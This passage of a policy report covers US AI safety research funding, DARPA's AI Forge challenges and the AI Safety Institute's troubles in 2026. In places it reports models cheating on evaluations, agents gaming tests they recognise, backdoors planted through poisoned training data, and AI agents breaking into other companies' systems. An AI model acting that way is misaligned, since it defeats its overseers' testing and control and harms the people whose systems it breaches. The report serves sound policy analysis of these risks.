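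The contest's totals are much smaller than those AI companies reported in 2026. That spring, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. Anthropic reported that its model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and produced 23,019 findings, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 97. OpenAI said in June that users of its tool had recorded more than 500,000 findings as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws*.

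The contest's lead was therefore short. Its final came roughly eight months before the flood of genuine AI-found flaws, which Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation dates to spring 2026 in Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Outsiders could not run the winning system for most of that time. The clearest gain is the flaws that the teams found and maintainers repaired in the meantime. Even that depended on the AI companies, since about 94% of the finalists' spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI.

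The contest may have done more to prepare people for the next problem, which is checking and fixing the flaws that AI models find. Security reports and enquiries to OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, rose from about nine a month to roughly 70. DARPA had rewarded systems for proving that a flaw was real and supplying a fix, and maintainers now need both. In a later pilot, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

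In June 2026, Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* reported that Trail of Bits had committed its whole security research organisation to a joint project with OpenAI, in which Trail of Bits staff check OpenAI's findings and help maintainers write patches. The contest probably made Trail of Bits better at this work, but the company was already established in security before it entered, so DARPA can claim only part of the credit.

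The finalists argue that their systems are also much cheaper to run. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 searching its code with Claude and get little useful information. Trail of Bits makes a competing tool, but price matters to a small hospital or a volunteer project.

### When prizes suit safety research

A prize works well when the sponsor can describe success but doesn't know who will achieve it or how. DARPA awarded no prize money in its 2004 race for driverless vehicles because none finished the desert course, but a Stanford team won the next year's race. The AI Cyber Challenge also attracted entrants with very different methods. A manager choosing among written proposals might well have rejected Fuzzing Brain, one of the smallest teams, which had AI write over 90% of its code, but it finished fourth.

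But few universities or small companies can work for two years in the hope of winning, so DARPA paid the finalists $2 million each after the semifinal. This made the contest more like an ordinary research programme that drops weaker teams at the end of a phase. Contests also duplicate work. All seven finalists separately built software for testing patches and tracking their spending on models, which DARPA could have supplied to all of them.

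The study by Zhang and colleagues shows how closely contestants follow the scoring rules. The contest gave teams little reason to invest in open-source models, which maintainers could run cheaply and adapt, and only one team used one in the final. It also didn't reward systems that could run on a single machine. The researchers suggest a separate track for each in future contests. They had either helped run this contest or competed in it, so their criticism of its design is more persuasive than their praise.

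Of the AI safety research areas that the White House assigned to DARPA, adversarial robustness suits a prize best, because judges can count successful attacks and many teams could compete using commercial or open-weight models. The judges would need to use new attacks for each entry, as in the Institute's hijacking experiments, and to penalise defences that block honest users.

Interpretability is poorly suited to a prize contest because it has no equivalent of the crash that proves a software flaw is real. Only a few companies could enter a contest that required access to the inner workings of an unreleased frontier model, and a $4 million prize would mean little to them.

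## AI Forge, the joint programme on interpretability, control and robustness

DARPA and NSF created AI Forge in response to the AI Action Plan. DARPA plans to pay university teams for projects of up to a year, and AI companies would supply models and computing power. Interpretability researchers need this support before they can start, whereas a prize pays only at the end. The Institute works with both agencies on the programme.

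### From the workshop to the first round

In January 2026, eight frontier AI companies met the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies at an AI Forge workshop. They agreed on a list of research problems, which DARPA published in June as fifteen "Critical AI Challenges for National Security". DARPA argues that military systems have to work where lives are at stake, act faster than people can supervise and pass strict certification. It believes companies neglect the problems these requirements create because solving them brings no immediate commercial payoff. The programme's manager told a conference on dialogue systems that the market would not solve them "organically" (Marge 2026, *Frontier AI for National Security*).

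The companies' agreement is good evidence that the problems are real, but weaker evidence that companies would otherwise ignore them, because a company might support public funding for work it needs anyway. DARPA has not publicly named the eight companies or described what each asked for.

DARPA launched the programme on June 1, 2026, and gave universities three weeks to describe what they could contribute. It received nearly 130 responses. By late August the first round of applications had closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. (GovSignals is the company that operates the programme's website.)

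### The fifteen challenges

| Area | Challenge | What DARPA wants |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Causal methods at scale | Tests of which internal mechanisms cause a decision |
| | Failures after long interactions | Root causes, found without seeing inside the model |
| | Automated interpretability | Explanations suited to each user, with constant checks on their accuracy |
| | Interpretable agents | A traceable account of an agent's goals, plans, tools and memory |
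| | AI for scientific discovery | Ways to judge results that experts can't easily check |
| Control | Steerable models | Models that recognise their limits and ask for guidance |
| | Provenance | A verifiable record of a system's parts and changes |
| | Sandboxing | Firm limits on an agent's actions and on where information goes |
| | Runtime control | Fast correction when an agent departs from its instructions |
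| | Predictive evaluation | Tests that forecast performance in real use |
| Robustness | Compromised training data | Models that withstand some malicious data |
| | Adaptive attackers | Defences that adjust as the attacker learns |
| | Multi-agent systems | Groups of agents that still work when an enemy controls some of them |
| | Continual learning | Models that keep learning in use without absorbing an attacker's data |
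| | Credible benchmarks | Measurements that officials can rely on when approving a system |

### Interpretability: finding causes

Many current methods show only that a feature is correlated with a decision. Suppose a model that looks for tanks flags 90% of the pictures in which a certain internal signal is strong, but only 10% of the others (all the figures are invented). An analyst might conclude that the model uses this signal to recognise tanks. To check, a researcher can switch off only the signal and rerun the model on the pictures in which it was strong. If the model still flags 88% of them, the signal has little effect on the decision. If it flags only 15%, the signal matters, and the researcher can look for what sets it off. If snow does, because most tanks in the training pictures stood in snow, an operator can predict that the model will miss tanks in summer.

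DARPA wants to turn academic experiments like this into methods that operators can use to predict, explain and audit a model's behaviour. A convincing result would be a forecast of the model's behaviour in new conditions that testers could check. This is a stricter standard than that of DARPA's earlier XAI programme, which judged explanations largely by how useful people found them.

Model size is a serious obstacle. A model may have several routes to the same answer, so switching off one signal may change nothing even if the model normally relies on it. A researcher could try switching off signals in pairs, but 1,000 signals make 499,500 pairs, and frontier models have far more than 1,000 signals.

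Another challenge concerns failures that appear only after a long series of steps. Existing tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs mostly cover short exchanges. Suppose an agent that orders spare parts misreads a unit at step 12 and orders the wrong quantity at step 200. If the system saved its state after every step, an investigator could restart the agent from step 100 and see whether it still fails. If it does, the cause probably came earlier, so the investigator would try step 50 next. Halving the range each time, the investigator would need about eight restarts to find the step. Because agents behave differently from run to run, the investigator might repeat each restart 20 times, which makes 160 runs.

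This search works when one step caused the failure. If the agent's behaviour drifted gradually, the failure rate would rise a little at each restart point and no single step would stand out. DARPA names gradual drift as part of the challenge. It wants tools that monitor a system continuously and keep records good enough to assign responsibility.

Automation could reduce experts' work, but DARPA warns that it could also produce fluent explanations that misdescribe what the model did. Users would then trust the system too much.

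### Control: systems that do what people intend

The control challenges cover a system's whole life, from training its model to limiting, correcting and approving the system in use. Two kinds of failure motivate the challenge on steerable models. Designers may describe their goal badly, so training rewards the wrong behaviour. A model may also learn something that works in training but goes wrong in a new situation. DARPA considers protections added around a model too brittle to prevent these failures. It wants a model that reliably estimates its own uncertainty and asks a person for guidance when the stakes are high.

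If a mistake costs *C*, a question costs *c*, and the chance of a mistake is *q*, a model should ask when *qC* is greater than *c*, assuming that the person gives the right answer. A supply agent whose mistakes cost $50,000 and whose questions cost $100 in staff time should therefore ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 0.2%. If it estimates the chance at 0.1% when the true figure is 1%, it will skip the question, saving $100 but losing $500 on average. Researchers therefore have to show that a model's estimates are accurate for small risks, which is much harder than showing that it is usually right.

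The challenge on predictive evaluation addresses a problem the Institute ran into when it found models cheating on its tests. DARPA says today's fixed benchmarks don't credibly predict how an agent will perform in use, and that capable agents can game a test once they recognise it. It wants testers to deliberately disrupt an agent's surroundings and to estimate the risk of rare disasters as well as average performance.

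Deliberately disrupting an agent's work can greatly reduce the number of tests needed to measure rare failures. Suppose an official will accept at most one disaster in 100,000 tasks. Testers who only watched the agent work would need to see about 300,000 tasks without a disaster to show, with 95% confidence, that it met this standard. But if disasters happen only when a data link fails, which occurs in one task in 1,000, testers can cut the link in every run. About 300 such runs without a disaster would show, with the same confidence, that the agent causes a disaster in fewer than 1% of tasks in which the link fails, which puts the overall rate below one in 100,000. The smaller test is not enough if disasters have another cause that nobody thought to test.

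### Robustness: attackers in the data and at the door

Frontier developers train models on so much internet text that DARPA thinks nobody can guarantee its integrity. The agency says even a small, fixed number of malicious files can plant a backdoor, however large the rest of the training data. IARPA's TrojAI programme looked for backdoors in finished models. AI Forge also seeks ways to train models so that malicious files can do only limited damage, even if nobody finds them.

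One known way to get such a limit is to split the training data into 100 parts, train a separate model on each part, and let the models vote. A malicious file sits in one part, so it can change only one vote. If 80 models give one answer and 20 give another, an attacker with 29 files cannot change the result, whatever the files contain. But each model learns from only 1% of the data, and no developer would train 100 frontier models in place of one. A useful method would keep some of this guarantee while limiting the lost accuracy and extra computing to what developers could accept.

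In the challenge on adaptive attackers, DARPA expects AI-enabled attackers to send thousands of probes a second, and it wants defences that detect the pattern and raise the attacker's costs. For example, if each probe costs two cents and succeeds 0.5% of the time, a success costs the attacker about $4 on average. If the defender closes an account after 20 failed probes and a new account costs $10, each account has about a 10% chance of success. The average cost of a success then rises to about $109, roughly 27 times as much, even though the model is no harder to fool.

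A well-funded enemy would readily pay $109, and the defence can also lock out honest users. If it wrongly closes one account in 1,000 each day, a service with 100,000 users would lock out 100 people a day. DARPA therefore wants researchers to test defences against adaptive AI attackers while checking that the system stays usable.

The challenge on credible benchmarks is closest to the Institute's own work. It calls for agreed categories of attack, common measures and repeatable tests that an official could use to decide whether to approve a system.

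### How a project gets its money

A nonprofit, Riverside Research, runs the forum through which universities apply. Each university may submit one proposal per round, on one challenge, so researchers first have to compete with their own colleagues. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes what happens next:

1. Riverside Research passes the five-page proposals to a Governing Council.
2. The council invites some of the teams to a pitch day, where they present in person or by video.
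3. The council chooses the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates their contracts.
4. The teams work for 12 months and then demonstrate their results to the council.

DARPA leads the council and NSF co-leads it, according to Marge. The AI companies have a scientific advisory board, and a separate board represents national security users. The Institute is listed as one of 13 government sponsors, but Marge's outline of the council names only DARPA and NSF. DARPA has not announced who will test the projects' results. The Institute would be an obvious choice, since NIST found several weaknesses in TrojAI's detectors when it tested them independently.

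DARPA tells companies that taking part will raise their credibility in national security and let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. The second benefit creates a conflict of interest, because a company that helps design the tests could favour those its own models pass.

The ownership rules favour wide use. DARPA told universities unwilling to share intellectual property not to respond to its request, *AI Forge Program* (2026). GovSignals says projects should release their work under permissive open-source licences. Such licences remove one barrier to the kind of spillovers that the energy studies measured.

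The rules on staff are tighter. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project. Other foreign researchers can take other roles if they get approval before the pitch stage. This makes it harder to find staff in a field where experienced researchers are already scarce. The lead researcher must also spend at least 20% of their time on the project, so students and junior researchers will probably do most of the work.

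### What $40 million buys

DARPA expected projects to cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more, with several awards a year. GovSignals gives a lower maximum award of $1.5 million for the first round, including university overheads. Cloud computing doesn't count towards that maximum, so the most expensive projects may receive considerably more than $1.5 million in total.

On October 8, 2026, the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, announced a research agreement with NSF. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Research Talent Exchange With DOE's Genesis Mission* reports that the first areas of joint work include the $40 million AI Forge initiative. The department's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, does not specify how many years the money covers.

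The table shows how many projects the money would fund. The last column assumes that a fifth of the money goes to running the forum and to computing.

| Cost of each project | Projects from $40 million | Projects from $32 million |
|---|---|---|
| $750,000 | 53 | 42 |
| $1.5 million | 26 | 21 |
| $3 million | 13 | 10 |

If the money lasts three years, with a round every six months, 21 projects would be three or four per round, so most of the fifteen challenges would have no project in a given round. If all 129 universities on GovSignals' list applied each time, about 3% would win. At the $250,000 per researcher-year assumed in the earlier example, a project's $1.5 million would pay six researchers for a year.

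On the day of the $40 million AI Forge announcement, 11 technology companies pledged a total of $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to science, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. OpenAI alone pledged $200 million, five times the figure for AI Forge.

A small budget can still pay for useful work if nobody else is doing it. Six researchers could produce a good benchmark for poisoned training data that every developer could use, but they could not compete with a company's safety team on a problem the company already takes seriously. AI Forge's value therefore depends heavily on which problems the council chooses.

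### Progress and the second agenda

AI Forge has not published any research results. In late August 2026, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. By early December, DARPA and NSF had not named any winning universities or the companies that would supply models. A project that started in January 2027 would demonstrate its results around the end of that year, almost two and a half years after the Action Plan asked for the programme.

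The agencies have already revised the research agenda, as they promised to do every six months. By late November, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* listed nine challenges instead of fifteen and a fourth area, AI Assurance. The new area covers whether people can verify an AI system's difficult results and keep trusting the system as conditions change. It includes checking scientific work beyond human expertise, which had fitted awkwardly under interpretability.

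Interpretability now has two challenges: predicting failures and establishing their causes. Control has three, including a new one on AI systems that do research and run experiments on their own. Of the two robustness challenges, one covers attackers who adapt and the other covers recovery after an attack. Poisoned training data, multi-agent systems and continual learning no longer have their own headings, though the broader challenges may include them.

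Regular revision keeps the agenda close to what current models can do, but the agencies changed the questions before they had announced anyone to work on the first set. The schedule is also uncertain, since in late November the website still said the next timetable would appear on October 23.

### Military needs and public safety

Switching off a company's chatbot is often the safest response to an attack, but a drone crew may need its software to keep working during one. Several of DARPA's challenges reflect this by requiring that a safeguard not make a system less effective in its mission. DARPA also holds that the benefits of continual learning, in which systems keep learning during operations, outweigh the risks. A regulator of medical AI could reasonably decide the opposite and require the manufacturer to test each update first.

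The programme's central hypothesis is that shared research in the three areas can help industry and federal agencies adopt AI faster. An agency could adopt AI sooner because the system had become safer, or because a new method of explanation had made officials more comfortable with it, and counting adoptions would not distinguish these cases. None of the fifteen challenges deals directly with harms such as large-scale fraud or bad advice to vulnerable people.

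Military and civilian needs still overlap a lot. A sandbox that keeps secret files away from an unclassified system could also keep one patient's records out of another's. Hospitals and banks need to know why an agent failed, just as armies do. Erwin Gianchandani, who heads NSF's technology directorate, said in NSF's launch announcement that the work would benefit national security and "ultimately, all Americans". The open-source rule gives this claim some support, since civilian developers could use the results without asking the military.

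The overlap makes it harder for DARPA to show that its money adds anything. Banks already have good reasons to pay for secure agents, so public money for sandboxing may crowd out private work. No bank needs an agent that handles several levels of classified information, so DARPA's contribution there is clearer, but the public gains less. Public safety would benefit most from projects that everybody needs and no company wants to pay for, such as shared benchmarks or proven limits on the damage from poisoned data. Both were on the first list, and the council could give them priority.

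Defence money may also change what university researchers choose to study. The large response shows that many universities want the money, but it probably doesn't show that they would abandon other work for it. A researcher who already studies attacks on AI could write a proposal about military systems without changing their methods much. The effect would be greater for someone choosing between military AI and, say, the safety of chatbots for children, since only the military research would qualify for these grants. With perhaps a few dozen projects, AI Forge is unlikely to redirect the whole field, but it could redirect a small specialty like interpretability.

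### One year of work on someone else's model

A year is a short time for university research. The Department of War also funds longer projects through its Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards* reports that the department chose 20 teams from 451 initial proposals in 2026, each to receive about $7.5 million over five years. That is about $1.5 million a year, the same as AI Forge's first-round limit. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes one winning team, which is building a mathematical basis for AI that combines learning from data with logical rules. A professor with five years of funding can hire doctoral students to develop a theory, while one with a single year will more likely use people already in the laboratory to test an idea they already have.

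The usual argument for short projects is speed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* warns that traditional bureaucracy could leave federal AI research permanently behind. It is sensible to spend a year quickly testing an existing idea on a current model, and the department's longer grants can support theory. The weak point is the follow-up to successful projects. A team can apply again, but its proposal has to fit the new round's challenges, which may have changed.

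Universities also depend on the companies for access. In the first round, AI Forge offered models and computing through the cloud and did not support teams that wanted to run models on their own machines. Ordinary cloud access lets researchers send requests to a closed model and read its answers, which is enough to investigate failures from outside but not to switch off the model's internal signals. Teams studying what causes the failures would need special access from a company, or they could use models with public weights and hope that their methods also work on closed ones.

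A company could also be reluctant to help researchers publish its model's faults. GovSignals says projects must qualify as fundamental research, which the government normally allows scientists to publish. But DARPA has not released the terms on which companies will provide their models, so it is unclear whether a company could review findings before publication or withdraw access partway through the year.

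## Money, staff, independence and influence on decisions

The Institute needs money to hire people who can find flaws in frontier models, and its findings matter only if companies or officials act on them. In 2026 it was short of money and lost two directors. White House officials also told it to stop publishing its assessments of models, though it continued testing them.

### A budget the size of one DARPA programme

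Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the Institute's funding for 2026 at about $15 million. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the other $5 million comes from a $10 million loan that the Institute is spreading over two years. The loan is from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal agencies' technology projects. The Associated Press reports funding of $10 million a year, which appears to exclude the loan. When the loan runs out, the budget will fall by a third unless Congress makes up the difference.

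| Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|
| $12.6 million | Three contracts in SABER, DARPA's programme for attacking military AI |
| About $15 million | The Institute in 2026 |
| $29.5 million | Prizes in the AI Cyber Challenge |
| $40 million | AI Forge, over an unstated number of years |
| About $4 billion a year | All of DARPA |

DARPA's total budget covers every kind of military technology, so its individual programmes are a fairer comparison. The AI Safety Institute, which tests models from every major American developer, has about as much money for a year as DARPA gave three contractors to attack vehicles and aircraft.

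$15 million would pay for 60 researchers for a year at the $250,000 each assumed earlier for universities, or 15 at the $1 million assumed for a leading AI company, with nothing left for computing. The institute's staff is less than a third the size of its British counterpart's, but Transformer reports that many people rate it among the strongest technical teams in Washington. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who previously led work on model alignment at OpenAI. An office this small depends heavily on a few such people, and the Associated Press reports that some staff have left.

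### Three directors in four months

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025, soon after the change of administration. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over in April 2026, and the White House forced him out four days later. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that officials acted after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon.

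There is a reasonable argument for the removal, since a director might go easy on a former employer or still own its shares. But most people who understand frontier models have worked for one of a few companies, and a director can let a deputy make decisions about a former employer. Christiano also kept his job despite his years at OpenAI, which makes it more likely that the objection was to Anthropic in particular, as some officials believed.

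Chris Fall replaced Burns within weeks. Fall had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science and been acting director of the energy research agency ARPA-E, according to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*. Fall resigned in July after about three months, and officials gave no reason. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that the resignation left the office without a permanent head while Washington was rethinking how to oversee frontier models. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, also became the Institute's acting director, and it still had no permanent leader in November.

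The White House was meanwhile taking a larger part in running the Institute. In October, Channel NewsAsia relayed a report by The Information that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had, about six months earlier, invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to co-manage it. That would have been around the time of Burns's removal. Under the October plan, three of the Institute's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

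The Associated Press reported on November 8, citing two former officials, that the administration had asked the Institute's officials to report informally to a White House office. This fits the plan but doesn't confirm that the three had changed jobs. Later that month the White House replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Cairncross was one of the two people who were supposed to direct the Institute's staff, and the change came within weeks of the plan becoming public.

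Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the Institute's findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the office more attention and money. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding, but the White House has muted some.

### The halt to published assessments

In May 2026 White House officials told the Institute to take down its announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI while they finished the executive order that Trump signed on June 2. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, attributes this to people familiar with the matter. Transformer's sources said that the Institute continued to test models.

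A week after the order, officials including Cairncross told the Institute to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out the order. Other officials were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that the Institute was already doing. A national security memorandum published around the same time named several security officials in its section on AI threats but left out the Institute.

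The halt continued even after the White House finalised the order's voluntary testing framework in early August, which removed at least part of the stated reason for it. Members of Congress asked that month why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press found that the Institute was still not publishing them. The halt applied to assessments of particular models, while guidance such as the uplift draft still came out.

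Companies can still receive the findings privately, so they can still make quick repairs like the one OpenAI made to ChatGPT Agent. Buyers who want to compare models lose more, as do researchers who would have reused the methods. The Institute also lost its only means of pressuring developers. It can't fine a developer that ignores a serious flaw, but while it was free to publish, the developer had to consider that customers might read about the flaw.

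### Who decided on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the models went offline. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. These were the first big decisions about releasing frontier models since the Institute began testing them. Commerce is the Institute's parent department and formally made the decision on Anthropic, but Transformer, which argues for a stronger Institute, concludes that the Institute was only peripherally involved in either decision.

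Fall reportedly received a briefing on the technical capabilities of the Anthropic models, and his staff at the Institute seem to have tested one of them days before it went offline. According to Transformer, Politico's list of the officials who weighed in on the first response includes Cairncross, Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the head of export controls at Commerce and three White House aides, but not Fall. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

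Political officials also argued over restoring access. Bessent and Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening the models. A deputy director of the National Economic Council pushed for terms closer to those favoured by David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to Trump, who warned that overzealous testing would slow deployment.

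The Institute can't publish its test results, so nobody outside the government knows what they showed. They may have supported the restriction, in which case politicians reached the same conclusion independently. They may have contradicted it, which would imply that the Institute needs more authority. Or they may have come too late for anyone to read, which would imply that it needs more staff.

A small part in the decision to block a model does not rule out a larger part in what came next. Fall's meetings may have settled which safeguards Anthropic had to add before the models could return. The GPT-5.6 case is even less clear. A government test may have led OpenAI to strengthen a safeguard during the delay, sooner than it otherwise would have, or officials may have spent the time arguing with one another while users waited for no benefit.

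The Institute may have become less useful to developers, or at least less visible. OpenAI and Anthropic both credited it with findings in 2025, but their published safety documents for these models list several vulnerabilities that British government testers found and none from the Institute. The Institute may have found nothing new, or it may have found classified flaws that the companies could not mention.

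### The White House accord and the consortium

After AI agents broke into other companies' systems, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of the main AI companies. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) dates the accord to September 2026 and lists leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia among the signers. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors", who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. They also promised to keep their systems from hacking others "in unintended ways".

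The auditors ask only whether an AI system behaves as its designers intended. Such an audit would catch rogue agents but could miss misuse, which the Institute has tested for since 2024. For example, a chatbot that helps a criminal write malicious software may be working as intended, because its designers wanted it to write good software.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in early October to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its leaders come from the intelligence agencies, the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, but none come from the Commerce Department. The Pentagon's member, Emil Michael, oversees defence research, including DARPA. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December the force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The accord is voluntary, and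 when the Associated Press reported on it in November, the administration had not said how it would check that companies kept their promises.

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked the Associated Press what government testing is for if companies also hire their own evaluators. One sensible answer is that the Institute could tell those evaluators how to test. Its guidance on benchmarks, cheating and uplift already covers much of what they will need.

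NIST has a body that could help to write such methods, though its record is hard to judge. NIST set up the AI Safety Institute Consortium in 2024 so that companies, universities and other groups could contribute to measurement standards. Membership grew from about 200 organisations to about 280, but NIST published no record of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. About a year after the Institute's first renaming, NIST relaunched the group as the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, with six task groups covering testing and evaluation, risks and impacts, the science of measurement, bias and other limits of generative tools, documentation, and chemical and biological security. NIST said it would admit qualified new members in the order they applied, which fills places quickly but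 does not favour those with the most to offer.

### Keeping a small centre that companies trust

The best argument for leaving the Institute as it is is its results. For example, its work led OpenAI to repair ChatGPT Agent, which no law required. Developers have also lent the Institute models with the safeguards removed, which a company would hesitate to give to an office that could punish it.

Companies also say they want the Institute to continue. In June 2026 OpenAI called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the government has things no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence, secure computing and expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. AI companies have an obvious interest in preferring a friendly tester to a regulator, but the argument about classified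 knowledge is still sound.

The events of 2026 weaken the case, because the companies' trust did not keep Burns in his job or the reports available. A voluntary centre depends on the goodwill of both the White House and the developers, and it can lose either without warning.

### Writing it into law with more money

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in late June, would write the Institute's current duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, told Transformer that the Institute could then do much the same work "maybe a little bit better". The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, would authorise $100 million. But a House rule stops bills like the Science Committee's from exceeding the Appropriations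 Committee's ceiling, which was $20 million. Even if Congress authorised $100 million, it would still have to appropriate the money separately.

A statute would make the Institute harder to abolish, and people may be more willing to leave well-paid jobs for an office that will still exist in three years. It would do less to protect the Institute's independence. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Institute's director under the draft. The White House could still tell the secretary to replace a director after four days. A fixed term for the director, or a duty to publish results within a set number of months unless they are classified, would deal more directly with what went wrong in 2026.

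### Moving it out of NIST

The same House bill calls for a study of whether to move the Institute to another part of the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency there. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State instead, because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with telling an American company that its product is dangerous. The Energy Department runs laboratories that already handle nuclear secrets, and it has agreements with AI companies on supercomputing.

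Moving the Institute from NIST to the Pentagon or the Energy Department would create a conflict in either case. After its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic would have good reason to hesitate to give that department a model without its safeguards. The Energy Department buys and develops AI for its own research. NIST has no comparable stake in any model, and its long experience in measurement helps explain why other testers reuse the Institute's work. A move would also take months of a small staff's time.

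### Giving a Commerce regulator binding powers

The strongest argument for binding powers is that the government already blocks models. The export controls on Mythos and Fable kept two products off the market, and no published standard set out what evidence Anthropic would need to bring them back. A law could require officials to test a model before blocking it, state their reasons and allow an appeal. Hashim and colleagues say Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the MONITOR Act, would in effect formalise the administration's current practice.

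None of the main proposals had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who tests | Power over models | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block a release | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release | Senate bill |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Revised version of a July bill |
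| American AI Security Act | NSA | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations | Introduced in the House in November |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody in advance | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown | Introduced in the House in July |

The SAFE AI Act would change the Institute most. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises civil penalties, emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and a federal minimum that states may exceed. Under the draft, government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before release. The Institute could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of their development, in effect forbidding fully automated AI research. Most of this would start 18 months after the bill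 became law.

The reach of the AI Kill Switch Act depends heavily on its definitions. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover a similar incident.

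Mandatory testing would require enough staff to finish evaluations on time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal under which the AI Safety Institute must evaluate every frontier model, but the developer may release the model if the evaluation is late. In an invented example, five developers each release four major models a year, and a proper test takes six people a month. Ten people could do all 20 tests if the releases were evenly spaced. But if three developers released models in the same month, as rivals often do, the ten would finish only one test and part of another, and the developers could release the other two models without a full evaluation. The American AI Security Act has a similar exception if the government misses its 30-day deadline, which can be extended by another 30 days.

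Companies' support for regulation also needs checking against the bills they propose. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in November for independent testing with government authority to block unsafe models, and for evaluators with "employee-like access". Six weeks earlier, a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating had leaked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

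Any bill that this Congress doesn't pass will lapse in January, when Democrats take over both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put their majorities at a minimum of 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Trump has resisted measures that might hold the industry back. To override a veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber if everyone votes, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor so far, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah.

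### Relying on independent auditors

Supporters of private auditing argue that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that lawmakers can't write perfect rules and leave them unchanged. He wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. Several firms could hire faster than one government office and pay salaries closer to those at AI companies.

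In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, which will make it harder for the government to keep its own testing neutral. Burns's removal is the kind of interference they have in mind.

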